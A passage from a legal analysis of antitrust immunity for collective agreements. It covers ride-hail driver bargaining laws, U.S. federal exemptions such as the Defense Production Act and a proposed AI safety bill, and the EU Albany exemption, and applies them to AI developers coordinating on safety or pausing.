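Active drivers are roughly the busier half, because each state measures them against the median number of rides over six months. Suppose 80,000 drivers are on the companies' lists and 40,000 of them are active. In Massachusetts, 10,000 signatures could give all 80,000 the same representative. Opponents can force an election by showing that 25% of active drivers want no representative. They have only seven days to do this if fewer than half of active drivers have signed for the representative, and they cannot do it if more than half have. California sets the figure at 30% and allows 30 days. These thresholds are much lower than the 65% of growers that the raisin programme needed, but that probably matters little to immunity,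 because Stone's reasoning in Parker depended on the state's decision to impose the programme, not on the size of the vote.

#### The words that claim immunity

Question 3 wrote the Supreme Court's tests into Massachusetts law. It declares a policy "to displace competition with regulation", states that Massachusetts "will actively supervise" the bargaining, and claims immunity for companies and drivers "to the fullest extent possible". California's legislature found that the benefits of the agreements outweigh their "anticompetitive effect", and said it intended the state-action exemption to apply to negotiations and other activities that the Act authorises or regulates.

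Either statute should meet the clear articulation requirement much more easily than Washington's taxi law. Their provisions for state supervision give less assurance of immunity, because after Ticor the drivers and companies will need evidence that the Secretary or the board read the agreement and made a decision.

#### The grounds of review

The Massachusetts Secretary of Labor must base her decision on the law's stated policies and the factors an arbitrator would consider. These include the cost of living, the companies' ability to pay, the effect on their services and comparisons with other trades. She can reject an agreement and recommend amendments, but nothing directs her to protect competition. The law provides that approved terms bind the industry "regardless of the competitive consequences". That doesn't defeat immunity, since a state's policy may be to restrict competition.

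In California, the board's general counsel must ask whether the agreement covers the required subjects, contains any forbidden term, advances the Act's goals, has anticompetitive effects beyond those the Act contemplates, and came from fair, arm's-length negotiation or arbitration. The counsel can demand more evidence and must give written reasons for recommending approval or rejection. These steps resemble those FTC staff recommended for state boards in 2015.

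The question about anticompetitive effects is the most likely to protect buyers. It is also the hardest to apply, because the Act does not list the effects it contemplates. Higher pay for drivers is obviously one of them. A term that costs a small company three times as much per ride as a large one may not be. The board, which usually handles public-sector labour disputes, would have to decide.

In California, the board also cannot approve an agreement that takes away a company's exclusive control over its product, pricing, software or algorithm. The companies may therefore agree on what they pay drivers but must still compete on what they charge passengers. Massachusetts limits bargaining to pay, benefits and working conditions but does not reserve control over prices to each company. For the heater makers, a rule like California's would let them agree on a test but leave each to decide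 how to pay for it.

#### How the agreement reaches outsiders

In Massachusetts the companies and the drivers' organisation negotiate only "recommendations", which have no force until the Secretary approves them. Her determination then binds every ride-hail company and driver in the state. This resembles the raisin programme. If the parties cannot agree, an arbitrator can write the terms, but these also need the Secretary's approval. Companies and drivers can challenge her decision in court, but a judge may overturn it only if it is arbitrary and capricious.

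California binds all but the smallest companies. The board ranks the companies by rides and adds them up from the largest until they reach 95% of the state's total. Suppose company A has 70% of rides, B has 24%, C has 4% and D has 2%. A and B together have 94%, so the board adds C, and the law covers all three. A and B can then approve an agreement alone, and once the board approves it, C must comply even if it voted no. D is not bound but may choose to join. A company that later grows into the top 95% becomes bound immediately.

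The agreement also binds the drivers whom the organisation represents, whether or not they joined it, but in a limited way. Its approved terms are minimum standards and cannot reduce rights that a driver already has by law or individual contract. The agreement also cannot restrict drivers' freedom to choose when and for whom they work, which Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, protects. An arbitrator can impose terms on matters such as paid leave and appeals by drivers whom a company has removed from its app, but because of Proposition 22 can only recommend pay above the legal minimum. A large pay rise therefore needs the consent of A and B.

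### Putting the laws into practice

Before the Massachusetts vote, Tufts Center for State Policy Analysis' *Question 3* predicted that industry-wide bargaining would probably face serious legal challenges. Axios' *Massachusetts' real ride-hailing unionization fight comes in 2025* (2025) reported that the companies had kept quiet during the campaign but would press state leaders to change the law. By late 2026, no court had issued a reported ruling on either state's claim to immunity.

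From May 2026, drivers' organisations in California could apply to represent the workforce. In June a state senate committee considered a bill that would let companies and drivers' organisations appeal to a court against the board's decisions on unfair labour practices (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2682 (Berman)*, 2026).

If the companies resisted, an agreement could take until late 2027. If an organisation had applied on the first day with 30% support, certification could take 60 days. The organisation would then have to wait 210 days before it could demand mediation, which could last 75 days, and arbitration could take another 105. Submission and review could add 101 days, for a total of 551 days, or about 18 months. A company could sue sooner, since the Chamber challenged Seattle's ordinance before any agreement existed.

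### Questions for the first lawsuit

Neither law lets an agreement take effect just because an official failed to object, so neither has the problem in Ticor. A court might still have to decide how long one approval lasts. A California agreement can run for five years, and its terms continue after that until the board approves a new agreement. Massachusetts allows three years at most and lets the Secretary revise the terms if market conditions change, though the companies must follow the old terms until she sets new ones. The Supreme Court has required an actual decision but has not said when that decision becomes too old. A plaintiff could reasonably argue that nobody is supervising a rate that officials last examined six years earlier.

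The talks are another weak point. Both states let competing companies form a joint committee, and in California the drivers' organisation can insist that the companies bargain together. Executives from rival companies will discuss drivers' pay, one of their largest costs, before any official has reviewed anything. The immunity clauses are meant to cover those talks but not a side agreement on passenger fares, and it may be difficult to prove what the executives discussed. California has also exempted mediation and arbitration sessions from its open-meetings law. AI developers who want a waiver for safety conversations would face the same difficulty, because it is hard to supervise a conversation unless someone from the government attends or keeps a record.

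As a second defence, Massachusetts law states that the labour exemptions in federal antitrust law should apply to drivers. A state cannot enlarge a federal exemption, but the drivers may already be covered. In 2022 the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts held that jockeys in Puerto Rico who refused to race in a dispute over pay could use the labour exemption even if they were independent contractors. The same reasoning could protect drivers who bargain together, but it would be less certain to protect the companies if passengers complained about an agreement among the companies.

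Company C's position is the closest to Hallam's, and its best argument may lie outside antitrust law. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else, partly because it gave private parties power over their competitors. California would answer that its board must approve the agreement, and that an arbitrator must consider whether the terms discriminate against small companies and new entrants. The drafters nevertheless provided for a successful challenge. If a newly covered company persuades a court to exempt it from a term, all the covered companies must enter emergency negotiations over that term. Normally companies with 80% of rides, including the two largest, can approve the replacement. If the court has held the 80% rule itself unlawful, every covered company must consent to the replacement,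 so Company C could veto it.

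## Federal approval, encouragement and exemption

A federal official's support does not protect an agreement between competitors from Section 1, because Parker immunity covers only state action. Only Congress can grant federal immunity, either by exempting agreements directly or by authorizing an official to approve them. In 1940 the Supreme Court denied immunity to oil companies that had acted on what they took to be the government's encouragement.

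### The oil companies' buying programme

In the early 1930s, independent refiners in the Midwest often had more gasoline than they could store, and they sold the surplus for whatever buyers would pay. These sales were small, but they lowered the price of much other gasoline because the major oil companies' contracts with wholesalers followed the spot price, the price for immediate delivery. In early 1935, the majors arranged for each company to buy the surplus of one or more independents, known as its "dancing partners". Spot prices rose and contract prices rose with them, though the majors had never agreed on a specific price.

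The oil companies thought the government supported them. In July 1934 Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, authorised an executive at Socony-Vacuum to act to restore markets that price wars had depressed. The defendants also said federal officials knew about their gasoline purchases. The Justice Department prosecuted them anyway, and a jury convicted them of conspiring to raise prices.

In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co. (1940), the Supreme Court voted five to two to reinstate the convictions of twelve companies and five individuals. Justice Douglas wrote that officials may have "winked at" the buying programme, but that this gave the companies no immunity. Congress had specified how an industry could obtain immunity, and the oil companies had not followed that procedure. If informal encouragement were enough, "virtual volunteers" would be deciding national policy. Douglas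 added that even formal approval would have ended in June 1935 with the statute that authorised it, and the companies kept buying into 1936.

The convictions also rested on an agreement about quantities. The Court held that taking surplus gasoline off the market to hold up its price was price fixing, and condemned it under the per se rule. Developers who agreed to hold back new models to keep subscription prices up would be in the same position, even if they never discussed prices.

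Official assurances can still help a defendant in a criminal case. In 1959 the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions after a state commission told them they could refuse. But the defence works only against the government that gave the assurance, so a landlord who overpaid for heaters could still sue the makers for treble damages.

### The White House accord

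President Trump and six technology executives signed an accord on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the one-page accord is not legally enforceable, and the executives signed for Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company pledges to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

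The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) cover all four commitments and contain no antitrust provision. Such a provision would have achieved little, because Trump can tell the Justice Department not to prosecute the signatories but cannot stop their customers or a state attorney general from suing.

The four commitments carry little risk under Section 1 because each concerns how a company supervises its own work, and none limits what it may charge or how fast it may build. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

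The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and these meetings carry more risk. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so the companies will have to settle much of this among themselves. An agreement on how to test models will probably fall under the rule of reason. But an agreement that nobody will release a model until all of them are satisfied with it is a pacing agreement, which the President's signature on the accord will not protect.

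All four defendants in Buist v. Anthropic signed the accord eleven days after the subscribers sued them. The subscribers can now cite regular meetings between the companies, and the White House's knowledge of those meetings is not a defense. Hindustan Times reports that Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. Unless Congress gives such a committee power to exempt agreements, its approval will confer no more immunity than Ickes's letter did.

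### The codes of 1933

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, the statute that had expired in Socony, was Congress's most ambitious attempt to turn industry agreements into law. A trade association drafted a "code of fair competition" and applied to the President for approval. He had to find that the association was representative and admitted members on fair terms, and that the code was not designed to promote monopoly or oppress small businesses. He could attach conditions to his approval, and could write a code himself if an industry produced none.

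Approval exempted the code, and anything firms did to comply with it, from the antitrust laws. It also bound every firm in the industry, including those that had opposed the code. A violation was a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $500 for each day it continued. The heater makers could have obtained immunity and an order against Hallam with a single presidential signature.

The Act did little to stop the codes from regulating prices and output. Many codes banned sales below cost or set minimum prices, and the first code limited cotton mills to two 40-hour shifts a week. In two years the government approved more than 500 codes, far too many for officials to study closely.

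The case against the Schechter brothers, who slaughtered and sold kosher chickens in Brooklyn, ended the system. Prosecutors charged them with breaking the Live Poultry Code for the New York area, which set minimum wages and maximum hours and barred sellers from letting customers pick individual birds from a coop. In Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions. Chief Justice Hughes held that Congress had given the President its lawmaking power without adequate standards, and that it could not let trade associations make laws merely because they knew their industries well. He also held that the brothers' wages and sales were local matters outside Congress's power over interstate trade.

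The second ground would matter much less today, because the Court has read that power far more broadly since 1937. The first still restricts how Congress could extend an AI safety code to developers that had not signed it. In 1940, two weeks after Socony, the Court upheld a coal law under which producers' boards proposed minimum prices and a federal agency could approve, reject or change them. Producers that stayed outside the coal code paid a 19.5% tax on their sales. The Court found no unlawful delegation to the industry, because the agency made the decisions and the producers only assisted it. Congress could therefore let frontier developers draft a code for the whole industry, as long as the statute set standards and an official applied them.

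### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 (Title 50 of the U.S. Code) already lets the President exempt agreements between competitors from antitrust law for national defence. It covers "voluntary agreements" between companies and the plans of action that carry them out. Unlike the 1933 codes, these agreements bind only the companies that join.

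#### From a finding to an agreement

The President must first find conditions that may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes. He can then consult industry about an agreement, or delegate this to a Senate-confirmed official. Before approaching companies, the official must get the Attorney General's approval, and must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days ahead. After an event that degrades or destroys critical infrastructure, the President can personally waive the duty to consult, but the official still needs the Attorney General's approval.

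The companies must draft the agreement in meetings chaired by the President's delegate, with representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC chairman taking part. The delegate must announce each meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead. Interested outsiders may attend unless the subject provides a legal ground for closing the meeting, such as secrecy. The delegate sends a verbatim transcript to both antitrust agencies, and the public can read it except for classified material, trade secrets and some other protected information.

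Two officials must then approve the text. The official who will administer the agreement must certify in writing that it is necessary and send a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must find that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved through a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement, and publish that finding.

The heater makers' surcharge would probably fail at this stage, for the same reason it would fail the indispensability condition in Article 101(3). Their testing clause might survive if the Attorney General believed that makers would not test for long enough unless they all did so together.

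#### What the protection covers

Approval lasts five years, and the same two officials can renew it for five more. Either official may end or change the agreement at any time, and anything the companies do after that under the old terms is not protected. A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out the agreement. The companies must keep minutes, transcripts and other records and let the agencies inspect them.

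The protection is a defence in civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. It covers both the drafting of an agreement and the finished agreement. A company must prove that it followed the statute and the agreement, and the government must have authorised and actively supervised the arrangement. If the approved plan provides for twelve months of testing and the makers privately settle on fourteen, the defence does not cover the extra two months. The defence also fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

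Section 708 does not forbid terms on price or output. For protection, buyers must rely on the Attorney General's finding and on the two agencies, which are required to monitor each agreement to protect competition. This protection could be adequate if the officials are diligent, and the transcripts give outsiders some way to check.

The Act may not protect Hallam from antitrust claims if the government orders it to follow a similar rule. One section protects companies from damages for obeying an order under the Act, but under section 708 no other part of the Act confers antitrust immunity. A judge would have to decide which section governs a customer's antitrust claim.

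#### Recent uses and present force

The FTC gives the example of an agreement to make ships available to the Department of Defense in a military emergency. In 2020 the government used section 708 of the Defense Production Act to let companies coordinate the supply of protective equipment and other medical goods during the pandemic. The Act's definition of national defence includes preparing for and recovering from national emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020).

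In June 2026 Trump invoked the section for makers of missiles and munitions. His memorandum cited fragile supply chains and limited production capacity, and he delegated the work to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, according to *Michael Cadenazzi* (Edwards, 2026). Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that the aim was to let the manufacturers cooperate in ways that might otherwise be anticompetitive. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the official in charge had been working on the agreement since about the previous September. About nine months of preparation would be a serious drawback for developers who wanted to pause within weeks of a failed test.

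Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, but section 708 has no expiry date. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) describes a September 2026 law that extended various expiring authorities, including those for defence production. The extension runs to 11 December, according to The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The government was still awarding money under the Act in late October, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). If the other powers lapsed, an agreement under section 708 would avoid the fate of the oil programme because the section would remain in force.

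A pacing agreement could plausibly qualify. Until 2009 the section required agreements to serve preparedness programmes and expand productive capacity, which a pause would not do. Congress then replaced those words with a general reference to national defence. A president could find that a model able to attack power grids poses a direct threat to national defence. However, the statute protects only agreements that the President initiates, and Trump has opposed slowing AI development.

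### The 2026 bills

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, have proposed an antitrust exemption specifically for AI. Their bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, goes further than the permission to talk that Amodei asked for. It would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about serious AI risks, and also companies that agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce those risks.

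The bill defines six groups of risks, including help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and autonomous self-improvement that could lead to any of these. An agreement to slow down to protect jobs would not qualify.

Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need his approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could stop training the same day. No official would attend their meetings, and nobody would have to keep a transcript. The public could not obtain the notice, so subscribers would see that the next model was late but not why.

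The bill relies on a strict test of purpose instead of supervision. A company sued by customers would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of its conduct serving other ends. If a sales manager at C had written that the delay would give her team another six months to sell the current model, C might still win, but a jury would have to weigh her email against the company's safety records. Under section 708, C would only have to show that it had followed the approved plan, unless the plaintiff could prove an unlawful purpose. Since all companies have commercial motives, the bill would give them less certainty than an approved agreement would.

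The bill allows limits on output that cartel law usually forbids, since the purpose of its second exemption is to limit development. Its safeguard on price is incomplete because the exemption for sharing information explicitly excludes price fixing, market division, boycotts and exchanges of price and cost information, but the exemption for joint delays does not.

An agreement that only set a price would probably fall outside the second exemption anyway, because a price is not a limit on training or release. Market division is harder to exclude. If A promised not to build models for biology and B promised not to build models for cybersecurity, both promises would limit risky development, but each company would also face no competition from the other in one market. The sponsors could close this gap by applying the same list to both exemptions.

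The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement was likely to increase the overall risk. The second ground would be useful if, for instance, a pause by careful developers left the lead to a careless one. The bill would not help the careful developers bind the careless one, since it contains no power to extend an agreement to companies that have not joined it.

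The bill takes its definition of "antitrust laws" from a 2015 statute on sharing information about cyber attacks. The definition also covers state antitrust law to the extent that it is consistent with federal law. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the statute has lapsed twice since the autumn of 2025 and that Congress has extended it only into early December. A lapse would probably not erase the definition, but the sponsors could avoid the question by copying it into their own bill.

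The annual defence policy bill offered another way to pass an exemption, because Congress treats it as must-pass legislation. Gold reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year, before negotiations. The effect of a narrow exemption depends on whether it covers only information sharing or also joint delays, as the Schiff–Banks bill does. An exemption for information sharing alone would leave Section 1's limits on price and output unchanged.

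Congress still had to finish the defence bill after the November elections, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December lawmakers were trying to attach chip export restrictions to it. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Schiff would then have to reintroduce his, though his party will control both chambers.

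### Guidance and review letters

Without Congress, the federal agencies can only state their own intentions. In 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into what should replace the guidelines on competitor collaborations that they had withdrawn in December 2024. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, argued that the withdrawal does harm mostly by deterring companies from starting projects. It cited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had begun to share information about attempts to copy their models but were unsure how much they could lawfully tell one another.

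The old guidelines contained a safety zone for collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of each affected market. ICLE wants the agencies to restore it, with a 25% limit for joint research, and to confirm that the rule of reason applies to open, non-discriminatory safety standards. Neither threshold would help frontier companies if, as seems likely, their combined share is well above 25%. The old zone excluded agreements that were illegal per se, and ICLE would keep that exclusion. Such guidance would make incident sharing and joint testing legally safer, but would not change the legal position of a joint pause or an agreed price.

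In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a single proposal they have described to it. The department keeps the right to sue later, but according to its policy, it has never brought a criminal case against applicants who made full disclosure and received a favourable answer. The procedure doesn't cover existing conduct, so the Buist defendants could get a letter only for future plans.

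According to ICLE, the Justice Department's 2020 letter on Avanci, a platform that licenses many companies' wireless patents together, said the department thought the platform unlikely to harm competition, partly because patent owners could still license their patents separately. A joint testing scheme would have a similar safeguard if each developer kept the right to release its own models. Developers who agreed to pause would give up that right.

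One expert the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 thought that review letters and FTC advisory opinions could reassure companies and set limits if the agencies answered promptly. The agencies have answered promptly before, and in 2020 they promised to respond to pandemic-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Another of the Chamber's experts thought review letters well suited to AI safety but wished for more confidence in the present agencies.

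### Asking the government for a restraint

Competitors may jointly ask the government for any of these protections, or for a law that slows all of them down. This rule comes from the Noerr case of 1961, in which the Supreme Court protected the railroads' campaign against truckers even though the railroads wanted to hurt a competitor and had disguised their publicity as the work of independent groups. The Court applied the rule to lobbying of executive officials in United Mine Workers v. Pennington (1965), and to petitions to agencies and courts in 1972.

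Companies lose the protection if they use the process itself to harm a rival, for example by filing baseless objections only to delay its permit. They also lose it when they bring about the restraint themselves. The steel conduit makers in Allied Tube were not protected because they had packed a private standard-setting meeting, and the resulting standard directly affected sales even where no government had adopted it.

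The case closest to a pause is FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990). About a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended poor clients at public expense, stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. Because the courts could not run without them, the city soon raised the rate to $35 an hour. The lawyers argued that they had been petitioning the government. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the boycott was how they obtained the law, not a result of it, and held it illegal per se.

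Frontier developers may therefore jointly ask Congress for a compulsory pause and obey one if it passes. If they jointly stop training until Congress acts, they are doing what the lawyers did, though for a better reason than raising their own fees. The heater makers may likewise ask the minister to extend their code, but charging the $50 surcharge before she answers is not petitioning.

Petitioning can also be evidence against a company. The Court noted in Pennington that a judge may let a jury hear about lawful lobbying if it helps explain the purpose of other conduct. That rule may help the subscribers in Buist, whose complaint cites the request for a waiver.

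## The European exemption for collective labour agreements

A collective labour agreement restricts competition by design. Workers can't undercut one another's wages, and employers who negotiate together stop competing over part of what they pay. The EU Treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition (Article 101) and has no express exception for unions, so in 1999 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had to decide how the prohibition applied to collective agreements. Under the resulting Albany exemption, an agreement falls outside Article 101 because of who negotiated it and what it is about. Courts consider government backing only after settling that question, whereas in Parker v. Brown it was the whole reason for immunity.

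### The textile pension fund

Dutch workers in the 1990s had a basic state pension tied to the minimum wage. Most also had a supplementary pension through their work, usually set up for a whole sector by a collective agreement between employers' associations and unions. Under a 1949 law, these organisations could ask the Minister for Social Affairs to make membership compulsory for every employer in the sector. The government had told parliament that it did not want some employers to gain an advantage by granting no pensions, according to *Opinion of Advocate General Jacobs* (Jacobs, 1999), the published advice that Francis Jacobs gave the judges before they ruled in the case. By the time of the case, 66 of the 81 sectoral funds were compulsory, and 80% of employees belonged to one.

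In December 1975 the minister ordered the whole textile industry, including Albany International, into a single pension fund. The fund paid a flat amount for each year of service, and Albany said that 50 years of work earned at most 200 guilders a month. In 1981 Albany bought extra cover from an insurance company so that its workers would retire on 70% of their final salary after 40 years, the usual Dutch target. In 1989 the fund adopted the same target, and Albany, which now had two schemes for the same purpose, asked to leave the fund.

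The fund refused. It had to release an employer only if the employer had run an equivalent scheme for at least six months before the industry asked for the compulsory order, which for Albany meant before 1975. It could have released Albany voluntarily, and the Insurance Board, the public supervisor, advised it to do so or at least to give Albany a period of notice. The fund replied that 110 of its roughly 8,800 members would leave. In November 1992 it demanded 36,700.29 guilders (about €16,700) in contributions, interest and costs. Albany challenged the demand before a local court in Arnhem, which referred the competition questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

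Albany's position resembles Hallam's, since the minister bound it to a scheme that its competitors had helped design. Albany's complaint was arguably stronger, because the Arnhem judge accepted that its own scheme had been similar to the fund's since 1989.

### From the Treaty's social aims to two conditions

Albany argued that employers and unions made an agreement that breached Article 101 (then Article 85) when they jointly asked the minister for a compulsory order. The agreement took away employers' choice of pension provider and kept insurers out of a large part of the Dutch market.

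In *Albany International* (1999), the Court of Justice rejected the argument by reading Article 101 alongside the rest of the Treaty. The Treaty required undistorted competition, but it also called for a social policy and a high level of employment and social protection. It required the Commission to promote collective bargaining and develop dialogue between management and labour. An agreement on social policy also let the two sides ask the Council, where the member states' governments vote, to turn their bargains into law. The judges accepted that collective agreements inevitably restrict competition to some extent, but found that the social aims would be "seriously undermined" if Article 101 applied when employers and workers jointly tried to improve working conditions. To give effect to both parts of the Treaty, the Court held that such agreements fall outside Article 101(1) because of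 their "nature and purpose".

Those two words became the exemption's two conditions. Under the bargaining condition, the agreement must result from collective negotiations between organisations representing employers and workers. Under the purpose condition, it must contribute directly to improving working conditions. The textile agreement met both because employers' associations and unions had negotiated it and a pension is part of a worker's pay.

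The employers and unions therefore never had to show that their scheme met the four conditions of Article 101(3). The Commission had warned that most collective agreements would fail to meet them because, in its view, the paragraph did not allow social objectives to be considered. Agreements that fail are void, so without some kind of exemption, much of European wage bargaining would have been in doubt.

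### The minister's order

Article 101 binds businesses, but governments may not make it ineffective. Under the Court's earlier cases, a member state breaks the Treaty if it requires or favours a prohibited agreement, reinforces the agreement's effects, or hands its regulatory power to private businesses. Albany argued that the Dutch minister had done this. The Court held that because the agreement was not prohibited, the minister's order could not reinforce a breach, and the Netherlands was free to make the scheme compulsory for employers who had not agreed to it.

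An American court would have asked whether the minister had studied the contribution rates and could have changed them. Jacobs found that only she could impose the order, that she had to consult two public bodies first, and that she had to end it when the fund changed its rules unless she declared that she had no objection. That is respectable supervision, but the Court of Justice did not rely on it or on the kind of inquiry an American court would have made. A labour agreement that meets both conditions can therefore bind outsiders after a lighter official review than a state-approved price would need in America. European law is stricter about extending ordinary trade agreements, which companies make without workers taking part.

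### The fund's monopoly

The order also gave the fund the exclusive right to manage the industry's supplementary pensions, which the Court examined under separate Treaty rules. The Dutch government argued that a non-profit fund with a social purpose was not a business. The Court disagreed because the fund set its own contributions and benefits, invested the money, and competed with insurance companies. The fund held a dominant position, which is lawful in itself but becomes unlawful if the exclusive right leads the fund to abuse it.

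The fund's monopoly survived because the Treaty relaxes its competition rules for businesses that perform a task of general interest, to the extent the task requires. The fund accepted every worker without a medical examination, charged an average contribution regardless of risk, and kept adding to the pensions of people too ill to work. A fund with 1,000 young members who cost €1,000 a year each and 1,000 older members who cost €3,000 each would charge everyone €2,000. If an insurer offered the young workers' employers the same cover for €1,200, those employers would leave, and the fund would have to collect €3,000 for each remaining member.

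Albany proposed a less restrictive rule, under which the state would require every employer to provide a pension of a certain standard but let each choose its provider. The Court left the choice of rule to the Netherlands, because member states have wide discretion over their social security systems. The equivalent for heaters would be a law that no heater may leak, with each maker choosing its own test. A minister who preferred the industry's code would have no comparable discretion, because heaters are not part of the social security system.

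Albany also objected that the fund both ran the scheme and decided which employers could leave it. In an earlier case the Court had refused to let a state give its public telephone operator the power to set standards for telephones that competed with the operator's own. The Court treated the pension fund differently because official guidelines specified when it had to grant an exemption, and because assessing the financial risk of other exemptions was so complex that the state did not have to give the task to a separate body. National courts still had to check that a refusal was not arbitrary or discriminatory. An AI code that let a committee of developers decide which rivals' safety tests were good enough would be much closer to the telephone case.

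### The Advocate General's narrower test

Jacobs had also advised that the agreement did not infringe Article 101, but he would have granted a narrower immunity. He rejected a general exception for social matters because the Treaty also had policies on transport and energy, and the Court had applied the competition rules to both. He found no fundamental right to bargain collectively in the law of the time, though the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has since recognised one. He accepted an immunity because the Treaty encouraged this kind of agreement, so its drafters must have assumed that it was normally lawful.

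He proposed that an agreement must come from formal collective bargaining, be made in good faith, and deal with core subjects such as wages without directly affecting third parties, including customers, suppliers and competing employers. He took good faith to mean that employers must not use an agreement on, say, working time to hide a serious restriction of competition on their product markets.

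Under that test, the only immune part of the textile agreement was the promise to pay a set contribution for each worker, because it concerned pay. The other two agreements, to run a single fund and to ask the minister to bind everyone, affected insurers and employers who had taken no part, so Jacobs considered whether they restricted competition. He thought that neither did. Sharing a pension fund is much like sharing an accounting office, and a joint request to the government restricts nobody until the government acts on it. The second point is close to the American rule from Noerr.

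The Court did not adopt Jacobs's requirements on good faith and third parties. This matters when an agreement improves working conditions but also harms outsiders, because under his test a competition authority could examine the harm and weigh it under Article 101(3). Jacobs offered the test tentatively, and a clear weakness is that every wage agreement affects customers through prices, so the result depends on whether a judge considers the effect direct. He answered that wages are one cost among many and that employers who pay the same wage still compete on how productive their workers are, which is convincing for wages but less so for opening hours.

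### Doctors, musicians and drivers

The bargaining condition assumes that one side is made up of workers. Self-employed people count as businesses under Article 101, as ride-hail drivers do under American antitrust law, and the Court has ruled several times on whether they can use the exemption.

Pavlov (2000) concerned a pension fund that self-employed medical specialists in the Netherlands had set up for their whole profession and that the state had made compulsory. The scheme was much like the textile fund, but the Court treated the specialists as businesses rather than workers. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's case note, *Pavlov and Others v. Stichting Pensioenfonds Medische Specialisten*, the Court reasoned that the Treaty contained no provisions encouraging members of the liberal professions to conclude collective agreements to improve their working conditions.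 The Court still allowed the fund because it thought pension costs had too little influence on the price of medical care to restrict competition appreciably.

The Court of Justice's *FNV Kunsten Informatie en Media v Staat der Nederlanden* (2014) concerned employed and self-employed musicians who stood in for absent members of Dutch orchestras. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-413/13, FNV Kunsten Informatie en Media*, a 2006 collective agreement gave the self-employed substitutes the same minimum rates as employees for the same work. Otherwise, an orchestra could have saved money by hiring only freelancers. The Court held that a union acting for genuinely self-employed members is an association of businesses, so the minimum fees it negotiates for them are subject to Article 101. But the exemption covers the "false self-employed", people whose situation is comparable to that of employees.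 The employer directs when, where and what work they do, and they share none of its commercial risk and form an integral part of its business.

A musician who wanted to know whether she could bargain had to apply those tests to her own contracts, and a wrong answer could put her in a cartel. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements* (2022) replaced some of this uncertainty with simpler categories. In the Commission's view, three groups of people who work alone are comparable to workers, so their agreements on working conditions fall outside Article 101:

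- people who earn at least half of their work income from one customer, measured over one or two years
- people who do the same or similar tasks side by side with that customer's employees
- people who work through digital labour platforms, such as ride-hail drivers

The Commission also promised not to intervene against some agreements that might fall inside Article 101. It presumes an imbalance of power if the other side represents a whole industry, has at least ten staff, or has a turnover or balance sheet above €2 million. In its example, three garages with turnovers of €700,000, €1 million and €500,000 are each too small to meet this test. If they negotiate together, their joint turnover is €2.2 million, and the mechanics who work for them can bargain collectively without Commission intervention. However, the promise, like American agency guidance, does not bind private plaintiffs, and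 the Court of Justice remains free to disagree with the guidelines, even about the three groups. Daskalova (2022), in *Rethinking Collective Bargaining for the Self-Employed*, nevertheless called the guidelines an important step and noted that they apply well beyond digital platforms.

Under the guidelines, the purpose condition also means that the exemption can cover only part of an agreement. If delivery platforms and their riders agree on fees and safety duties, the exemption covers those terms. If the same agreement gives each platform its own part of the city, that clause is market sharing and probably illegal. Ride-hail platforms may agree with their drivers to pay them €10 a ride, but if the platforms agree among themselves to charge passengers at least €10, they are fixing prices. California's ride-hail law similarly left each company in control of its own prices. Employers may talk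 to one another before they bargain, but only as far as the bargaining requires. If talks with the riders fail and the platforms then all set the pay they had discussed, the exemption no longer protects them.

### How closely to examine the purpose

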